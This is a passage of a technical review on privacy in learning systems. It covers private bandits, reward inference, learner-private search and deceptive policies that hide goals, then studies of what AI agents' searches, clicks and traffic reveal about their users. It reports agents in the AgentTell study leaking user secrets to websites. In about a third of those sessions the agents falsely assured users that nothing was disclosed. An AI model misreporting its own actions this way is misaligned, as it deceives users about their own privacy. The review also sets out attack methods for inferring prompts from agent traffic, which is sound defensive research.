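The learner can get a stronger privacy guarantee by first playing every arm b times and by multiplying the variance of its draws by c. Over T rounds, η is then √(T/(c(b + 1))). To bring η down to 1 over 100,000 rounds, c(b + 1) must be 100,000. In Ou and colleagues' simulations, regret was lowest with moderate values of both b and c. With no initial plays, the draws had to be so noisy that the learner's estimates didn't converge.

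### One patient is hidden, the best medicine is not

Suppose 100 patients have taken a medicine and ε is 1. One patient's result changes the cure rate by at most 0.01. The Laplace noise on the rate has a standard deviation of 0.014, which is enough to hide that patient's result.

A medicine that cures 20 more patients in every 100 has a cure rate 0.2 higher, which is about 14 times the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Even chance variation in who recovers is larger than the privacy noise here, typically shifting a rate near 50% by 0.05. The group version of the guarantee also allows a difference this large to show in the log. Raising the cure rate by 0.2 means changing 20 results, so a given log may be up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely in one case as in the other.

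A smaller ε doesn't hide the objective unless the learner also fails to learn. Suppose a hospital's log looked the same whichever of two medicines had a cure rate 0.2 higher. In at least one of the two cases, the hospital would have to give the worse medicine to at least half its patients, and so would cure at least one fewer patient in every ten. A learner with low regret gives most patients the better medicine, so an observer can see from the log which one it is. Even with an ε of 0.1, the table implies that about 96% of patients receive the best medicine.

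Researchers who design privacy-preserving bandits generally want the result to be public. Asi and colleagues describe publishing which treatment works best without revealing patients' medical histories. *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (Jourdan and Azize, 2025) includes the recommended dose in the algorithm's differentially private output, along with every dose tried and the point at which the trial stopped.

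The stopping point can also reveal how close the arms were. Under strong privacy, Jourdan and Azize's lower bound on the length of a trial is roughly proportional to (1/ε) × the sum of 1/gap over the arms, where the best arm's gap is its lead over the runner-up. With two doses, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 190 patients for a gap of 0.2 and 380 for a gap of 0.1. Their algorithm stays within a factor of eight of the bound when the allowed error is very small, so an observer who knew exactly how it decided to stop could estimate the gap from the trial's length.

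### The attack on private policies

In these bandit problems, the private information is a person's result. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues asked in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) whether differential privacy can protect the reward function itself. They treat the function as sensitive because developers may build it from people's data.

The researchers used 24 versions of FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Half the grids had 25 squares and half had 100. They trained agents with eight combinations of learning algorithm and privacy method, at nine privacy budgets ranging from ε = 0.1 to no privacy, and repeated each experiment ten times.

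Prakash and colleagues tested an attacker that knew the map and the finished policy. It reconstructed the rewards with Ng and Russell's widest-margin method, adding a preference for small rewards. The researchers compared the reconstructed rewards with the true ones on four measures, including how many squares had the wrong sign. None of the measures showed a clear trend as the privacy budget changed, so the researchers concluded that a private policy does not make the reward private.

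A flat curve is weak evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The error was similar even without privacy, which could mean that the attack always succeeds, or that it recovers so little from an unprotected policy that noise can't make it much worse. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because many reward functions fit the same policy and the attack picks just one. The distance measures also count a different reward function as an error even if it would produce exactly the same behaviour.

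In one of the reconstructions Prakash and colleagues show, the attack clearly recovered a barrier on the right of the map, but in another it wrongly made a dead-end corner appear rewarding. Among the learning algorithms, the error was largest for deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and smallest for value iteration, which calculates the value of every square directly.

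The amounts of noise are harder to reconcile with a successful attack. For the two deep-learning methods, the standard deviation of the noise was 1 at an ε of 10, 150 at 0.105 and 94,229 at 0.1. A policy trained with noise of 94,229 should contain almost no information about the rewards. If the attack reconstructs the rewards equally well from such a policy, much of the reconstruction probably comes from the map.

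The repeated runs raise a similar puzzle. At an ε of 0.5, the noise in value iteration had a standard deviation of 83, yet the variance of the reconstructed rewards over 20 runs in one of the larger grids was almost zero, around 10⁻¹⁹. Fresh noise of that size should have changed the policy from run to run. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the runs may have all used the same noise. If they didn't, either the noise hardly affected the policies or the policies hardly affected the reconstruction.

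The budgets may not mean what they appear to. Prakash and colleagues call two reward functions neighbours if the distance between them is at most 1. Suppose a reward of 1 could be in either of two corners. Moving it takes two steps, removing it from one corner and adding it to the other, so with an ε of 0.1 any outcome can become at most e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely (ignoring a tiny δ). An agent that headed for the correct corner 90% of the time would still have to head for that corner at least 74% of the time after the reward had moved to the other one. A guarantee this strong would hide the objective, but it would also make the agent useless.

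Almost all the agents in the experiment earned similar returns, which suggests that the reward functions did not have this protection. Standard private deep-learning methods calculate the noise needed to hide one training example, but moving a reward from one corner to another changes every example that involves either corner.

A simple control would help settle the matter by giving the attacker a policy trained on the same map for a completely different reward function. If the reconstruction got no worse, the attack would not be using the policy. Prakash and colleagues used the simplest attack available and expect better ones to make the problem more serious. A better attack might also recover more from unprotected policies than from private ones, and then the curve would no longer be flat.

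### Can privacy make gaps easier to read?

Differential privacy may even help an observer estimate how much better one option is than another. Petriconi and colleagues call the connection between differential privacy and recovering a learner's beliefs an open question. The argument here is an inference from the results above, and no one has proved or tested it.

Private learners explore more. Shariff and Sheffet proved that, in a long enough run of n rounds, any ε-private learner with reasonably low regret will probably play an arm with gap Δ at least ln n / (100εΔ) times. In the table, an ε of 0.1 raises the number of patients who get the 50% medicine from 18 to 233. Guo and colleagues' lower bound on an observer's error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so it falls by a factor of 3.6.

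A smaller lower bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, though, and for DP-KLUCB the advantage probably disappears. If the true cure rate is 50%, chance typically shifts the observed rate by 12 points with 18 patients. With 255 patients, chance shifts it by only 3 points, but the privacy noise shifts it by another 16 if ε is 0.1 and the batches started at one patient and doubled, since noise is then added eight times. The hospital bases its choices on the noisy rate, so both errors affect an observer's estimate from those choices.

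The case is stronger for Thompson sampling, where the extra noise affects the learner's choices but not its estimates. Suppose a learner has played each of two arms 2,499 times and estimates that one is better by 0.2. The posterior for each arm has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the learner plays the better arm almost every time. It would do the same if it estimated the gap at 0.3, so an observer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

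If the learner multiplies the variance by 100 for privacy, each spread becomes 0.2. It then plays the better arm 76% of the time if it believes the gap is 0.2, and 86% of the time if it believes the gap is 0.3. An observer who knows the spreads could estimate the believed gap to within about 0.02 from 500 actions. Much more noise would hide the gap again. If the learner multiplied the variance by 100,000, it would play the better arm 50.9% of the time, which is too close to a coin toss to tell apart with 500 actions.

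To use these percentages, an observer needs many actions from the same policy, which some private algorithms provide. He and Zhou's method applies one policy to a whole batch of new users before each private update, and *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) also keeps the policy fixed within each batch. DP-KLUCB's batches don't help, because every patient in a batch gets the same medicine.

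## What does it cost a learner to hide what it is searching for?

Differential privacy hides the individual patients but not which medicine is best. To keep the answer itself secret, a learner has to search differently, which takes longer. Tsitsiklis and colleagues worked out how much longer, using the model behind the pricing story in the first section. The learner is looking for a number between 0 and 1. It picks a number, is told whether the target is at least that large, and picks again. An eavesdropper knows the learner's strategy and sees every number it picks, but none of the replies.

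The quickest method is bisection, which halves the remaining range with each query. The firm that tested $40, $20, $30, $25 and $27.50 was bisecting. Narrowing the range to an interval of width ε takes log(1/ε) queries (all logarithms in this section are to base 2), so 20 queries narrow it to about a millionth. But the eavesdropper only has to copy the last query, which is always within ε of the target.

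The learner could instead query a fixed grid of numbers spaced ε apart. It would then make the same queries whatever the target was, so the eavesdropper would learn nothing. But the learner would need over a million queries to reach the same accuracy.

### Accuracy, tolerance and privacy level

The compromise between these extremes is described by three numbers. The learner's accuracy is ε, so its final estimate must be within ε/2 of the target. (This ε is not the privacy budget of the previous section.) The eavesdropper's tolerance is δ, so its guess succeeds if it is within δ/2 of the target. The privacy level L limits this success, and a higher L sets a tighter limit.

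Researchers define L in two ways. If the target is random and equally likely to be anywhere, no eavesdropper may succeed with a probability above 1/L. If the target is fixed, its location has no probability distribution, so the definition requires that the targets left possible by any sequence of queries take at least L intervals of width δ to cover.

Suppose a firm wants to price a machine to the nearest cent, somewhere below $10,000. A rival would be happy to know the price to within about $5 either way, and the firm wants a privacy level of 8. This corresponds roughly to ε = 2⁻²⁰, δ = 2⁻¹⁰ and L = 8. Xu and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such a firm needs:

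| Search | Queries needed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection, no privacy | log(1/ε) | 20 |
| Private, fixed target | At least the larger of log(1/ε) + L − 8 and log(δ/ε) + 2L − 4; at most the larger of log(1/ε) + L and log(δ/ε) + 2L | 22 to 28 |
| Private, random target | log(1/(Lδ)) + L × (log(δ/ε) ± 2) − 1 | 70 to 102 |
| Fixed grid | 1/ε | 1,048,576 |

The bounds apply when δ is at least 2ε and at most 1/L. If δ were above 1/L, the rival could beat the limit by guessing blindly. For a random target, earlier results had put the answer in this example between 20 and 143.

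### Late queries cost the most

Finding a random target takes about log(1/(Lδ)) + L × log(δ/ε) queries, which is 7 + 8 × 10 = 87 here. The firm can make the first seven by plain bisection, which narrows the price to a range of about $78. Even if the rival knows that range, its guess counts as correct only if the price falls within a window of about $10 around it, so its best guess is right one time in eight, which is what the firm allows.

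After that, each halving would help the rival as much as the firm. The firm still needs about ten queries close to the target to get from $10 down to a cent. The rival could pick one of the later queries at random and guess that price, and it would succeed too often if more than an eighth of those queries were close to the target. The firm therefore has to make about 80 late queries, about 70 of which only keep other prices looking plausible. Xu and colleagues' lower bound uses this kind of rival, which ignores the early queries.

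Hiding from a rival takes fewer queries when the rival needs a more precise answer. If the rival had to know the price to within two cents, the firm would need about 31 queries instead of about 87, since it could bisect safely for much longer. Xu and colleagues consider this case important in practice because a competitor often wants the answer for the same use as the learner.

### A cheaper and weaker promise

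With a fixed target, the firm needs at most eight more queries than bisection, but the protection is much weaker because the search counts as private unless the rival can guess correctly for every possible target.

The strategies behind these low numbers test L narrow intervals, each of width ε, early in the search. If the target is in one of them, the firm carries on as if it weren't. If it is in none of them, the firm bisects openly and its last queries close in on the target. The eavesdropper can't tell which happened, so all L intervals remain possible. But if every price is equally likely, eight one-cent intervals will contain the target in only about one search in 131,000. In all other searches, a rival who names the last test price will be right, even though the search counts as private at level 8.

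Xu, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Learner-Private Convex Optimization*, call a closely related guarantee "arguably the weakest". They think it suits settings such as a criminal trial, where a prosecutor must prove a conclusion rather than show that it is likely. They recommend the random version for pricing and for training machine learning models. A rival can profit from a guess that is likely to be right, so the firm with the machine should expect to need 70 to 102 queries.

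Finding a random target takes more queries than finding a fixed one, and the difference grows with the privacy level, L. At L = 64, a fixed target takes 134 to 138 queries and a random one takes 515 to 771.

### Noisy answers and several numbers

Customers' answers are noisy, because each survey reaches only a sample of them. Xu and colleagues also studied a learner that receives answers that are each wrong with some fixed probability. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to L × log(δ/ε) + log(1/ε), with a multiplier that depends on the noise. When the answers are only slightly more accurate than chance, halving that advantage roughly quadruples the multiplier.

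The theory gives only loose bounds on that multiplier. If each answer is right 75% of the time and the firm only needs its average error to be within half a cent, the bounds for the machine are about 130 and 28,000 queries. If the firm also wants its error to exceed that limit at most once in M searches, it needs additional queries in proportion to L × log M.

Hiding several numbers at once seems to take fewer extra queries per number than hiding one alone. Suppose the firm is pricing three products, each with the same accuracy and tolerance as before. Bisection would take 60 queries. Keeping the triple private at level 8 takes 72 to 96, if the questions about each price depend only on earlier answers about that price. The increase is smaller because the rival succeeds only by getting all three prices right, so the firm can let it get each one right half the time (½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛). If each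 price is valuable by itself, the firm has to protect each at level 8, which takes 210 to 306 queries in total.

### When the learner sees the slope

The firm's surveys might also show how fast revenue rises or falls as the price changes, which is the slope of the revenue curve. The 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues extends the theory to a learner that sees the full slope of an unknown *convex* function, one that curves upwards like a bowl, and looks for its lowest point. (Looking for the top of a hill-shaped revenue curve is the same problem upside down.)

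Knowing the slope can make both learning and hiding trivial. Suppose the firm knows that its revenue curve is a parabola, so the slope changes at a constant rate. If the slope is 8 at $2 and 4 at $4, the firm can work out that revenue peaks at $6. A rival who sees only the test prices of $2 and $4 learns nothing about where the peak is.

If the curve could have almost any convex shape, the slope at one price reveals little about where the minimum lies. Xu and colleagues proved that the full slope barely helps in this case. In the example with ε = 2⁻²⁰, a fixed target takes 24 to 28 queries with the full slope, compared with 22 to 28 with yes-or-no answers. With a random function, the learner again needs roughly L times log(δ/ε) queries. The number of extra queries privacy requires therefore depends a good deal on what the learner knows about the curve's shape before it starts.

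Privacy adds even more queries when the slopes are noisy. Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found that limiting the eavesdropper's chance of success to 1/L multiplies the total number of queries by about L, ignoring logarithmic factors. Getting within ε of the lowest value of a steeply curved function normally takes on the order of 1/ε noisy queries, so it takes about eight times as many when L = 8. The eavesdropper's tolerance hardly affects the total.

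Tang and colleagues originally defined privacy as requiring every eavesdropper to fail for every function. No learner can meet that requirement, because an eavesdropper who always guesses "$6" without looking at any queries will be right whenever the answer is $6. After Xu and colleagues pointed this out, Tang and colleagues corrected the published definition, restricting the result to eavesdroppers who initially favour no answer and update their beliefs consistently.

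### Hiding a purpose

An agent that already knows its goal can hide it without extra queries, but it has to act less efficiently. Tsitsiklis and colleagues cite a result that when an agent takes detours to a secret destination, an observer's chance of predicting the destination is inversely proportional to the length of the journey. Halving that chance therefore doubles the travel time.

In planning problems, the secret is usually a reward function. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs*, give the example of rangers who want to patrol where the animals are without showing poachers where that is. They proved that the rangers can't hide this by making their patrols as random as possible while still earning some minimum reward, whenever that minimum is above what a completely random patrol would earn. The rangers still visit better places more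 often, and this randomness only rescales the rewards an observer infers. An observer who knows exactly how often the rangers take each action in each place can therefore use standard inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that ranks all policies correctly.

Chirra and colleagues compared this with policies that deliberately include some poor choices. The full version of the paper, *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024), gives the average correlation between the true rewards and those the observer recovered, where 1 would be perfect recovery:

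| Policy | Randomly generated problems | FrozenLake, 25 squares |
|---|---|---|
| As random as possible | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Misleading (three variants) | 0.43 to 0.77 | 0.17 to 0.46 |

Potential shaping could lower a correlation without hiding anything that matters, but the misleading policies also hid more on a second measure designed to ignore shaping. The correlation also depended on the size of the map. With 100 squares instead of 25, it was only 0.56 for the random policy.

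The user of a misleading policy can limit how much reward it loses by setting a minimum reward. This control is its main advantage over adding differentially private noise during learning, which made the agent's reward vary widely from run to run. The two methods hid the objective about equally well. In the randomly generated problems, the correlation was 0.30 for the best misleading policy and 0.31 for the noisy learner, and on two grid maps the difference was 0.06.

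Misleading an observer about the reward can also make the agent's next move easier to predict, because the misleading policies, unlike the random ones, always take the same action in the same state. A poacher who only wants to know where the rangers will be tonight may prefer a predictable policy. Chirra and colleagues suggest ways to restore some randomness, but these either take more computing or risk falling short of the minimum reward.

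Other studies report much smaller losses of reward. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) simulated the defence of a computer network and tested deception against three standard inference algorithms. Every form of deception gave the observer false beliefs, while the system kept at least 98% of the reward available to it. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the observers included people, who identified the true reward function less reliably when they watched a deceptive agent than when they watched an honest one.

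A small loss can also mean that the agent has hidden very little. Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, add noise to the rewards before the agents plan. In one test, two agents had to meet on one square of a 16-square grid. With a moderate privacy budget of 1.3, they lost about 5% of their total reward on average. With a strong budget of 0.1, the loss depended on how much the meeting was worth:

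| Reward at the goal | Highest possible chance that the goal stays the top reward | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 108% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 1.5% |

A loss above 100% means the total reward became negative. Privacy reduced the reward only a little in the second case because the noise almost never changed the goal. The exact rewards were private, but anyone watching could still see where the agents were heading.

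Most of these results assume an unsuspecting observer, who could as easily be an auditor as an adversary. Chirra and colleagues also tested two observers who knew about the deception, and both did worse than the ordinary method. But these observers used simple methods that the researchers had devised themselves, so a better method for informed observers may exist.

Observers can also improve with practice. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an observer that learns the agent's true destination after each trip and updates its predictions. Existing methods for hiding a destination deteriorated badly over repeated trips. An agent that changed its routes after each trip did better for a while but kept falling behind the observer. Cao and colleagues report that planning for the observer's learning can sustain the deception, though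 they tested this only on grid maps. A loss measured on a single trip may therefore understate how much an agent gives up to keep its destination secret over many trips.

### Pricing and federated learning

The firm with the machine can hide its price because it searches first and acts on the answer later. The hospital in the previous section and the shop with three app prices can't, because they act on what they learn while they are still searching.

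The theory is based on the number of queries, as if they all cost the same. This is reasonable for surveys, where asking about a misleading price costs no more than asking about a useful one. But a firm that tests prices on real buyers loses sales at every bad price. The price also stays secret only until launch, so hiding it is worthwhile only if the rival could benefit from a few months' warning.

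Most firms need less precision than one part in a million. Suppose a product will cost at most $64 and the firm wants to find the best price to within a 25-cent interval. If it accepts a one-in-four chance that a rival guesses that price to within $2, it needs 9 to 25 surveys instead of 8. This assumes the rival starts out thinking every price is equally likely. A competitor in the same market probably knows that some prices are likelier than others, and will guess right more than one time in four.

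In federated learning, an eavesdropper who joins as a user sees the queries (the versions of the model that the central server sends out) but not the other users' corrections. Xu and colleagues note that the last version alone gives a fairly good approximation of the final model, which may have cost millions to train. Encryption and secure hardware could hide the versions, but they are expensive, and many phones lack the hardware. Extra rounds of training take a long time because communication with the devices is slow.

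The mathematics fits neural network training less well. The best results are for finding a single number, and those for several numbers require the problem to split into a separate one for each. A neural network's parameters depend on one another, and its training problem is generally not convex. Xu and colleagues call their model "highly stylized".

Another difficulty is that when there are several numbers to estimate, the eavesdropper counts as failing if even one estimate is outside the tolerance. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the eavesdropper's misses are independent. The eavesdropper could miss only about two parameters on average and still have just a one-in-eight chance of getting every one right. The training would count as private at level 8, but the stolen model would probably work as well as the original.

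*Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (2023) notes that earlier researchers had calculated what share of queries a learner needs for secrecy but had not addressed how to apply this in practice. Even a working method would protect only models that stay on the server. If the company installs the finished model on its users' phones, the eavesdropper gets a copy too.

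## What do AI agents' actions reveal about the people they work for?

The learners in the previous sections learned by trial and error which price, medicine or machine was best. An agent built on a language model usually starts from an instruction in plain words, and nearly everything it does follows from that instruction.

Suppose someone asks a research agent how to tell whether a friend is depressed and where the friend can get help. The language model splits the request into smaller questions and sends them to a search service. It opens the most promising pages, takes notes and decides whether it knows enough. If not, it searches again, and at the end it writes a report. Other agents operate a web browser for their user, clicking links and filling in forms. Either way, outsiders see part of what the agent does:

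| Observer | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| Search service | The text of every query |
| Website | Every page the agent opens there and every option it chooses |
| Internet provider or office network | Which websites the agent contacts, and when |
| Anyone on the line between a user and an AI company | The size and timing of encrypted messages |

None of these observers sees the instruction, but each can try to guess it. The agent's actions reveal the principal's purpose, in the sense used in the first section, and often facts about the principal as well.

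### A list of websites

Some people run a research agent on their own computer so that no AI company sees their requests. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider could still learn. Encryption hides the pages, but a computer normally looks up each website's address and names the site when it connects, and the provider can often read both. The provider can therefore list the domains visited, such as a clinic's or a newspaper's, with the time of each visit and the amount of data transferred. This list is unusually long for a research agent, which visits 70 to 140 domains for each request.

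The attack has three steps:

1. Run the same kind of agent on requests like those the user might make, and record the domains it visits for each.
2. Remove advertising and tracking services from the lists, along with very small transfers.
3. Show a language model five of these lists with the request behind each, then show it the user's list and ask what the request was.

In the main test, Jeong and colleagues tried this on 20 requests from a public collection, using GPT-Researcher as the research agent and GPT-4o as the guesser. GPT-4 scored the guesses by reducing each request to its aim, the kind of source it calls for and its subject, then comparing guess and original on four scales from 0 to 1. The guesses averaged 0.77 for matching the aim and 0.735 for matching the kind of source. The paper's statement that the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in a request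 is based on these two averages.

The measure is meant to accept a question about work visas across southern Europe as a good guess for a request to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain, because an agent would visit similar websites for both. It therefore doesn't follow that the observer guesses 73% of requests correctly. The measure makes more sense for an advertiser, who mainly wants to know the user's interests, than for a competitor who needs the exact question. The subjects matched less well, at 0.52, and when a language model simply rated how similar the guessed and actual requests were, the average was 0.415. Two browser agents revealed less than GPT-Researcher, with scores of 0.54 and 0.565 for the aim.

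An internet provider may miss some visits, for instance because many websites share one delivery network. Jeong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with part of the list hidden. The last column gives a language model's rating of the agent's report at the same level of coverage.

| Share of domains | Same aim | Same kind of source | Overall similarity | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
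| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.415 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.300 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.225 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.185 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.095 | 7.65 |

The first two scores hardly fall until the observer misses more than four fifths of the visits. Even when the observer sees only 2% of them, which is one or two domains, the guesses score 0.345 and 0.41, so part of every score probably comes from plausible guessing with almost no evidence. As a simple defence, the agent could skip most of its visits, since the last column suggests that its report would be about as good.

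### A guess from one session

Guessing a request takes much less data than estimating a learner's reward. The rival in the pricing examples needed hundreds of price tests and had to know how the shop learned from them. One session can be enough to guess a request, because the observer already knows a lot about language and the web. Visits to clinics, a helpline and a forum on depression suggest much the same request whichever agent made them. When Jeong and colleagues left out the five examples, the score for the aim fell only from 0.77 to 0.665.

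A reconstructed request shows only what someone asked for, whereas the gaps between a shop's prices show how much the shop values each price. For example, a list full of websites about depression doesn't show whether the user is ill, worried about a friend or writing an essay. It also reveals little about any goals the language model itself may have acquired in training.

Several sessions together reveal more about the user. Jeong and colleagues had a language model write a week of requests for each of a set of invented people, whose profiles listed 32 traits each. Each week had seven sessions of three to five requests, which reflected five of the person's traits. For 35 of these people, another language model then guessed all 32 traits from the domains the agent visited alone. For most people, 12 to 14 guesses scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the most exposed person 19 did.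 After only three sessions, the usual number was 6 to 10.

The most accurate guesses were about health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90). Most adults in the United States have health insurance and few are veterans, so these two traits might have been easy to guess without the log. Employment status (0.88) has more possible values and is harder to guess that way.

As a defence, the agent can research decoy requests alongside the real one. With five decoys, the score for the aim fell from 0.77 to 0.565. The average reduction across all six similarity scores in the study was 29%, the figure Jeong and colleagues report for their defences. But the agent has to do six research jobs instead of one, and the observer can still often tell what kind of thing the user wanted. Decoys written for a person with conflicting traits made guesses about work-related traits 24% less accurate, but guesses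 about habits were as accurate as before.

### Search queries

A search service sees the text of an agent's queries, not just the domains it visits. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with access to the private files of a shop called Lee's Market, which it works for. The agent searches the web twice for the shop's traffic growth in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in a company document. The next question requires it to search the web for something else that was 15%. None of the three queries reveals much alone, but anyone who reads them in order can work out that the shop's online traffic grew by 15%.

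Gurung and colleagues built 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between invented company documents and web pages in this way. A second language model saw only the web queries and tried to infer private facts. The table shows the results when a small model, Qwen3-4B, did the research.

| Research agent | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked a private fact, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
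| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve them without leaking | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training for success alone made the leak worse, partly because the agent learned to send more web queries, 7.4 per task compared with 3.8 before. The third agent was trained with a penalty for queries that gave away private facts, either alone or in combination with earlier ones. It sent 5.1 queries per task, but only 17% of them named the company, compared with 43% before training. Telling the untrained agent to avoid leaks reduced them to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less.

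The 6.5% figure depends on which observer reads the queries. On 100 of the tasks, the original observer found leaks in 7.3% of the third agent's runs, while a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, found them in 14.3%. Opus also judged whether its own guesses were right, so the higher rate may reflect better guesses or more generous marking. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to invite leaks, so ordinary research would probably leak less.

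### Clicks

Agents can also reveal facts about their users without typing anything. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, along with both useful and irrelevant facts about the user. In one example, the user needs glucose test strips and has recently divorced. An agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a category of products for divorced people.

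On Amazon, one agent based on GPT-4o revealed irrelevant facts about its user 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times in typed text. A filter that checked only what the agent typed would have missed most of these disclosures. On eBay, however, the same agent revealed more through typing (58 times) than through navigation (28 times). In these totals, revealing a preference for Bluetooth counts the same as revealing a divorce.

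In a small test with 13 invented users, Roh and colleagues told the agent not to use irrelevant information, but disclosures rose from 59 to 86 per 100 actions. They suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant facts. Deleting those facts before the agent started worked better, and in most settings it also raised the agent's task completion rate, by up to 18 percentage points.

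### A secret from another website

Deleting facts in advance doesn't help if the agent picks them up while it works. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that visits both remembers what it read on the first. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union's membership list. Later the user asks it to sign them up for a community event. The event's website lets people register through several organisations, including the union, or independently. If the agent registers through the union, the website's operator can infer that the user is probably a member.

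*AgentTell* contains 20 scenarios like this one, each about a different kind of secret, such as the user's occupation, bank or subscription. Each scenario has five versions, for a total of 100 tasks. On the first website, the agent has to read a record that contains the secret. On the second, it chooses from a list that has one option for each possible secret and at least one general option that also completes the task. Before the agent starts, the user tells it, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

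Shahriar and colleagues ran 9,760 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In 7,630 of these, the agent visited the first website and so had information to keep private. It chose the matching option in 61.1% of those 7,630 sessions.

An agent might also choose an option for other reasons, perhaps because its name is familiar or it comes first on the page. To check for this, the researchers had the agent go straight to the second website without a secret in the remaining sessions. It then chose a general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% when it had a secret. The researchers also shuffled the options in every session and gave the agent each possible secret in turn. Agents chose a particular option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched their secret, but in only 1.2% when they had a different secret.

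Suppose the website knows that a user belongs to one of five organisations and considers them equally likely. If the agent registers through the union, the website can infer from these percentages that the user is about 93% likely to be a member, since 61.1 / (61.1 + 4 × 1.2) is 0.93.

In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes, before it reached the second website, that it would not share what it had learned. It still revealed the secret in 56.7% of these sessions. In 34.5% of all the sessions with a leak, the agent wrongly assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing. In one case, Claude opened a help page for Premium subscribers and then said it had used the plan's name only "internally", to find the right page.

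This explanation suggests that the models equate telling a website something with typing it. Some users might prefer the page for their own plan, so part of the 61.1% may reflect a reasonable guess about which of two wishes matters more. But the users are still left with a false idea of what the website knows.

How much agents revealed depended on the type of secret and on whether they had needed it for the first task. Knowing the user's bank raised the share of matching choices by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 83 points for personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items, such as a document the user owns. In scenarios that allowed the comparison, the increase was 71 points when the agent had needed the secret for the first task and 32 points when it had only come across it. Agents wrote the secret into their notes in 93% of sessions where they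 had needed it and 26% of sessions where they had only come across it. Once the secret was in the notes, they revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases.

An agent could protect its user by carrying over only the information the next task requires. Erasing everything between websites would be safer, but it would make many ordinary tasks impossible. Shahriar and colleagues tested agents only on simple websites they had built, and agents might behave differently on real ones.

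### Encrypted traffic

A virtual private network routes all traffic through another company's computers, which can hide the list of domains from an internet provider. Jeong and colleagues consider such tools the only robust protection. But the provider can still see the size and timing of the encrypted packets, which also carry information.

Song, Wang and Martin (2026), in *PersonaFingerprint*, had agents browse ten real websites while playing one of 15 characters, such as a careful bargain hunter or a fast skimmer. From 1,000 packets, a classifier identified the character about 84% of the time. These characters were instructions to a language model, so the result may not carry over to real people, but it shows that an agent's instructions shape its traffic.

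Traffic between a user and an agent that runs on a company's servers is just as revealing. An agent that draws a picture typically sends a short description, pauses and then transfers a large file, while a plain conversation produces a steady flow of small packets. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to identify which of 50 agents someone was using, with 87% accuracy.

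The agents a person uses can reveal their job, since programmers and medical researchers use different ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and guessed three groups for each user. The guesses included the right group 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants, whose agent preferences the researchers knew. Three random guesses would include the right group about 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

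Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied teams of agents working together on tasks such as fixing software or analysing contracts. An observer who saw the packets between the agents and their language model could identify, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task the team was doing. With the traffic of only one team member, accuracy was 66.5% to 78%. It fell to 52% when the observer had practised on teams that were organised differently, for example with a central planner instead of direct contact between all members. The observer also knew that the task had to be one of the ten, which a real observer would rarely know.

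Even a simple chatbot conversation can reveal its topic to someone watching the encrypted traffic. Chatbots usually send their answers a word or part of a word at a time, and encryption doesn't hide how long each piece is. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated ones. They estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were about this topic, then for 17 of the 28 models they tested, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

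The data are not enough to support that estimate. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 4,000. At that rate, there would be two or three false alarms in 10,000 conversations and at most a 20% chance of finding the one that matters. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about this projection.

Real observers also face practical obstacles. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, points out that traffic analysis requires access to the network path and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider. The analysis gives only a probability and doesn't identify the program or user responsible.

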